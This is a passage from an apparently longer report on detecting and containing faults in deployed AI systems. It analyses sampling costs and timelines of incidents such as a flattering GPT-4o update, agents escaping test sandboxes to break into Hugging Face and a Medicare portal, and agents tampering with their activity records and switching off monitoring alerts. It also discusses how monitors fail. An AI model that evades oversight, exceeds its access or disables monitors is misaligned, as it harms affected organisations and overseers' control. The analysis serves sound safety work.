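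The cost of human review is easier to estimate. If reworking a claim takes 20 minutes, the insurer's 50 claims a day take almost 17 hours, or the full working time of two people. Raising the sample to 200 claims a day would take eight people. Managers can compare the cost of six more salaries with how much sooner the larger sample would detect a fault, as calculated earlier.

More alerts also require more staff. Chen and colleagues note that false alarms delay work on real incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues expect balancing sensitivity against workload to become harder as systems grow. These observations don't establish how many alerts one person can handle, so an organisation has to measure that itself, for instance by recording how many staff close each day and how many they leave unopened.

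### Smaller organisations that depend on a supplier

Smaller organisations have fewer people to do this work and often less access to the system. In the hospital survey, 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI, compared with 96% of the largest. Independent hospitals were also far less likely to use it than those in a hospital group. Among hospitals using it, 80% had models from the developer of their record system. Larger hospitals and those in groups were more likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally, so the small and independent hospitals that most need outside help probably check the least.

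Suppliers hold some of what customers need to monitor AI systems. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, and that suppliers released new features faster than customers could arrange to monitor them. Privacy promises to other customers can also prevent a supplier from sharing its logs. Of the eleven developers that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described ways to trace or monitor their technology after it reaches customers. Microsoft, for example, sells tools for continuously evaluating applications.

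A small organisation should therefore negotiate for access before it buys. It needs advance notice of model changes, exportable logs of its own cases, and prompt warning when another customer reports a fault that could affect it. If the supplier refuses, the organisation can still record what it sent, what came back and what staff did with the answer. With that record, it can run stored tests and rework a sample of cases without the supplier's help.

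Small organisations also face a statistical difficulty, because they need to check as many cases as large ones to detect the same fault. Suppose a smaller insurer settles 200 claims a day with the same agent. To notice a rise in errors from 1% to 2%, it still needs to rework about 790 claims. If it reworks five a day, the same share as the larger insurer, that takes 158 days instead of 16. In that time the agent makes about 316 extra wrong settlements, almost as many as at the larger insurer, but among a tenth as many customers.

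Several small insurers, or the hospitals in a group, could pool their results to find a fault in a shared model sooner. Pooling would miss a fault that affects only one insurer or hospital, such as a badly connected data feed, so each would still need some checks of its own.

A small insurer can also give the agent less to do. At 200 claims a day, staff might be able to approve every refusal and every large payment before it takes effect, which would be much harder at 2,000. The agent would save less work, but fewer of its mistakes would reach customers while the insurer collected enough evidence to recognise a fault.

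## How long real incidents took to notice and stop

Microsoft's records compare many incidents but don't give times in hours or days. Companies' accounts of single incidents give some of these times. The table below covers six incidents, five from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and one from Anthropic.

| Incident and setting | Start | First signal and its source | Human review | Containment | Change to monitoring |
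|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update (deployment) | 24 April 2025 | Expert testers' doubts before release; usage data and user feedback after it | By 27 April | New instructions to the model late on 27 April; rollback began on 28 April and took about 24 hours | Tests for flattery before release; doubts about behaviour can block a launch |
| Degraded Claude responses (deployment) | 5 August 2025 | User complaints, early August | Late August | Rollbacks on 2, 4 and 12 September; a further fix from 4 to 18 September | Continuous quality tests on live systems |
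| Access to Australia's Medicare portal (setting not stated) | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI's review of past activity, 11 August | 11 August | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI service (testing) | 26 June 2026 | Security alert, 27 June | 27 June; staff let the test continue | Service offline on 5 July; tests resumed on 7 July | Tighter access rules, but no reported change to monitoring |
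| Break-in at Hugging Face (testing) | 8 July 2026 | Security alert, 19 July | 19 July | Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July; last known copy of the model family shut down on 29 July | Monitoring of models' reasoning during tests; a 30-minute limit for deciding on a pause |
| Agent reaches an outside service (training) | 20 September 2026 | Automated monitor, after about 15 minutes | 3 minutes later | After about 2.5 hours | Better detection of unusual network traffic; revised response procedures |

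The dates for the Medicare portal and the times for September come from Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report that relays OpenAI's statements. An agency report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, also gives the 15-minute and 3-minute figures. The other rows are based on the companies' own publications.

These cases aren't a fair sample, because both companies chose what to publish. As in Microsoft's records, faults that nobody noticed are missing, as are any that an engineer fixed quickly and never wrote up, so typical detection times could be longer or shorter than these. The accounts also don't show what would have happened if the same company had checked more or less often.

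### Tests that passed while users complained

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and completed it the next day. By Sunday, usage data and feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. The full rollback was slower. It started on Monday and took about a day because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

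The update generally did well on stored tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well to it.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the test relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved. The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, because customers would be satisfied with an agent that pays every inflated bill in full.

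OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model more flattering. This supports Srivastava's advice to limit how many small patches an organisation can make before it retests the whole system. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour that worries its testers, even when the numbers look good.

The Claude failure was harder to recognise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run Claude. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Updates on 25 and 26 August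 introduced the other two bugs. One of these bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic's normal checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small group of users. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

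A rough calculation shows how an average can hide such a fault. Suppose an automatic grader marks 10% of normal responses and 20% of misrouted ones as poor (both rates are invented). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of poor responses rises from 10% to 10.08%. With the same error limits as for the insurer's claims, Anthropic would have to grade about 870,000 responses to detect that rise. If 16% were misrouted, it would need about 2,300. If it graded only responses to short requests that reached the long-input servers, about 70 would be enough. Testing each part of a live system separately can therefore help far more than testing the whole system more often. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to catch such errors.

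Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two because the change was standard. An organisation that retests only after major changes would not have retested after this one. Keeping complaints and all changes, however minor, on one timeline would make it easier to see when the two coincide.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, so engineers couldn't examine many of the responses that went wrong. User reports gave them bad answers to examine as well as a warning. The insurer could let customers attach the agent's letter when they dispute a decision. User feedback was among the first signals in both of these incidents, which is consistent with Microsoft's experience, where people reported 38% of AI incidents.

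When the incident ended also depended on which platform a customer used. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status log, reported on 12 September that mitigations for each issue were in place and that no problems were continuing. But the routing fix was fully rolled out only by 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and by 18 September on Amazon's. At most 0.18% of requests on Amazon's platform had been misrouted, but an insurer waiting for its supplier's all-clear should still ask whether the fix has reached the platform it uses.

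### Early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, during a test of how well several models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, so the test could measure their full ability. They were not supposed to have internet access but gained it, mainly to look for answers to their test questions. OpenAI's technical report states that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

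Staff had seen warning signs well before then. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. On 26 June, agents gained administrator-level control of an internal service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity made the service fail, and staff took it offline on 5 July.

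In June, the alarm came within a day and people investigated it, but the test ran for another week. More frequent checks wouldn't have changed the on-call team's decision, but a fixed response might have. For example, Eide and Holt require a robot to move to a safe state immediately if it suddenly leaves its permitted area.

Information also didn't reach the people who needed it. An internal team had seen part of the agents' message exchange in May, and responders had noticed it in June, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about it or understand its significance. Similarly, when the radiologist corrects one report and tells nobody, the safety officers don't learn about the error.

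OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents had internet access again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Three attempts to get out had failed on 6 July, but that gave little assurance that later attempts would fail too. By the formula for clean test records, three failures in three independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Past failures are also a poor guide to the next attempt when agents keep trying new routes. Srivastava's conditions for resuming, which include a check by someone outside the team that made the repair, are meant for restarts like this one.

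Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and eight days after they had first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July, the two companies compared the stolen credentials they had each found and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

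The tests then stopped quickly, but the models took longer to shut down. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with the model family involved had ended. It later found another copy, which it shut down on 29 July. An organisation can withdraw a model quickly only if it has a list of every place where the model runs.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests, so more frequent checks elsewhere would not have helped. In August, OpenAI extended this monitoring to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

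Under the new rule, staff are also expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They now need a reason to continue after such an alert, whereas the June test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

### A fast alarm and a slow stop

Less than four weeks after OpenAI published this rule, an agent in training reached a public chatbot on the internet, although its environment should have prevented this. The agent had been told to identify the author of a blog post. The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the contact, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Mediafax reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

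If those two and a half hours began with the outside contact, detection and the start of review took 18 of about 150 minutes. An instant alarm would have saved 15 minutes, while stopping the run 30 minutes after the alert would have saved about 105. In the exposure formula, nearly all the remaining room for improvement was in response time.

It isn't clear that anyone broke the 30-minute rule, which covers only the most severe alerts. OpenAI found that its monitor hadn't given all such cases the severity rating OpenAI expected. A deadline tied to severity fails when the rating is wrong, so for a few events, such as a payment above the limit, the insurer should set deadlines that apply regardless of the rating.

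Some conclusions drawn from the alerts were also wrong. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it requested was treated as a sign that it hadn't got out, even though its requests had reached outside services. The test should be whether the agent got past its limits, even if it didn't get what it requested. If the insurer's agent sends a payment above its limit and the bank happens to reject it, the customer loses nothing, but the limit has still failed and the next payment may go through.

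OpenAI revised its response procedures and added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent a repeat. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. These steps address the route the agent used, but only a drill or another incident could show how quickly staff would stop a run after a different kind of alert.

### Incidents that surface long afterwards

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal. It opened public files and some private ones. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September.

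Neither delay had much to do with how fast an automated check runs. Nobody at OpenAI recognised the access as a problem when it happened, and people discovered it only when they went back to look. The month between discovery and notification was twice the 15 days that the EU will generally allow for reporting a serious incident once its postponed rules apply.

Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should treat it as a red flag when an agent meets a refusal on one route and then tries another, as this agent did. This trigger needs no judgement about the agent's motives, but it could cause many false alarms, because a well-behaved agent also looks for another source when a web page won't load. It would work better if it covered only refusals based on permission, not ordinary errors. Arora also expects current monitors to miss slow,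 persistent attempts and coordination between agents that each look harmless.

Reviewing a large amount of old activity is expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, and Mediafax reports that it will take several months. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity.

A smaller organisation such as the insurer can do the same at much lower cost. Whenever it learns of a new kind of failure, it can write a check for it and run the check on stored records as well as new claims. This works only if the records still exist. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have found nothing after a 54-day delay.

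Organisations sometimes learn of incidents from outsiders. On 29 July, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that a configuration mistake had given models internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. One model attacked a real website that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July also came from outside, and OpenAI took four days to connect it with its own tests. Organisations therefore need someone in charge of reports from partners and victims who can check them the same day against the organisation's own activity.

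### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

On 30 October 2026, The Tribune reported that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and tested it on a simulation of the July incident. OpenAI said that the new system could have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In August, it had claimed that an earlier version could have given more than a day's warning.

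The length of the warning depends on when the 30 minutes start. The technical report dates the agents' renewed internet access to 00:06 UTC on 8 July and the first confirmed disclosure of data by Hugging Face's systems to 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after the renewed access would have given about 76 hours of warning. Either "more than 30 hours" is a cautious figure, or the replay treats a later step as the start of the escape.

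OpenAI designed the replay, ran it and reported the result. It had already used findings from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour in past runs, so the replay may overstate how well the monitor would detect a new incident. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in the monitor's development. It would also count false alarms on ordinary runs, because a monitor that raised an alarm every half hour regardless of what was happening would also have caught this incident.

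An early alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI believes they would have had time to intervene before the agents reached outside services. That is plausible, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, and in September, under the new procedures, they took hours to intervene. The replay tests only detection, and most of the delay in June and September came after detection.

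The benefit of the wider coverage is easier to judge because it closes the gap that mattered in July. For models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the system now monitors every test and every reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. For models above a lower level of capability, it covers most work but not all. The system combines probes that examine a model's internal activity, reviewers that assess its conversations and use of tools, and investigating agents that search transcripts and system records. These layers could fail in different ways, so one might catch what another misses, but no published test shows how often they all miss the same event.

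Agents can also interfere with the systems that monitor them. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened one of its monitoring systems and switched off alerts. In the Hugging Face case, according to Arora, roughly one agent in five had tried to tamper with the records of its own activity. Someone therefore needs to check the monitor by means that the agents can't alter. The insurer should give its agent at most read access to its logs, and have staff from outside the agent's team plant a known event each month to confirm that an alert still reaches a person.

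### What set off the 11-day pause and what ended it

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 after an 11-day pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* attributes the pause to the research model that gained limited internet access in September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also links it to a growing number of reports of out-of-control agents, including some that went beyond their tasks on US government websites.

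The dates suggest that the September incident was the immediate cause of the pause. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day the agent reached the chatbot. OpenAI's public disclosures about government websites began on 23 September, according to The Indian Express, so the publicity came too late to have caused the pause. But OpenAI already knew about the Medicare portal, which may have made it more willing to pause. It is unclear whether a written rule required the pause or executives decided on it that day.

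OpenAI had also paused in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It explained that rapid progress in its research had made stronger safeguards more urgent. A failed barrier set off the September pause, which also covered internal use of its frontier models. The August pause reflected lower confidence in the safety argument as a whole. Software can't monitor a threshold for that kind of doubt, so it needs a scheduled review or a manager who is willing to raise it.

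Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed those weaknesses, restricted network access, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitoring noticing. A difficult route might still exist, and the agents in July had spent days working on difficult routes. The published accounts give no pass mark for the tests, so an outsider can't tell how close the decision to restart was.

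There is even less independent confirmation. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions out of monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These may not be the faults that OpenAI fixed during the pause. Even so, the evidence for the restart comes from OpenAI, which wanted to restart, so it would not meet R-BED's requirement for independent verification where the possible harm is severe.

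Pausing a training run is also less disruptive for customers than pausing a service, because none are waiting for it. The delay can be expensive for the developer, but it doesn't leave 1,700 claims unsettled each day. When GPT-4o and Claude went wrong in use, OpenAI and Anthropic kept both services running and repaired or replaced the faulty parts. An organisation that runs a system for customers can learn more from those two responses than from the 11-day pause, if it has an earlier version to return to.
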